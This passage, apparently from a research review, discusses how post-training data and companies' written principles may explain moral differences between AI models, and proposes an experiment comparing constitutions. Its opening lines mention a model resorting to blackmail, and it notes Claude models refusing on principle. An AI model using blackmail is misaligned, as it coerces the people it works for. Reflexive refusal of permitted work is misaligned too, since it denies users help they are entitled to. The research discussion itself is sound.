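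This makes it hard to prevent inheritance by deleting bad examples. A company could remove every reply that recommends blackmail and still get a model that resorts to it. Moral habits might pass between companies in the same way when one company trains its model on text from another's, which would help explain why competing companies' models agree. But Engels and Nanda did not test moral verdicts, so whether models inherit those in this way is an open question.

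### Which company differences this could explain

Post-training can produce some of the differences between companies' assistants. In Philosophy Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly avoided moral language, while Claude models often refused on principle. Fine-tuning examples could teach either habit, since fine-tuning on WildChat alone made models much more neutral. Fine-tuning data could also explain the wide gap between Grok 4 and the GPT-5.4 models in helping people get around bad rules, since it can produce large shifts without any change to the base model.

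It is less certain that the companies' written principles cause the differences in their models' priorities. Claude's strictness about honesty matches its constitution, and training on documents about the constitution changed how Claude models behaved. But Anthropic combined those documents with carefully written examples and other training, and has not published a comparison with a model trained on another company's principles.

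Post-training is a weaker explanation for differences that base models already have, such as the preference for "love" or "freedom" in Gemma and Llama. It could reduce these differences or leave them in place, depending on the data and method. DeepSeek and Qwen tend to agree with each other and disagree with American models on a few contested dilemmas. This pattern could come from pre-training or post-training, and nobody has tested which by putting one country's base models through the other's post-training.

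Researchers could test the role of written principles without access to a frontier company's base model. They could train one copy of an open base model on Claude's constitution and another on OpenAI's Model Spec, using the same methods and amount of text, then give both copies the same contested dilemmas. Repeating this with a second base model would fill in all four columns of the table of hypothetical refusals.
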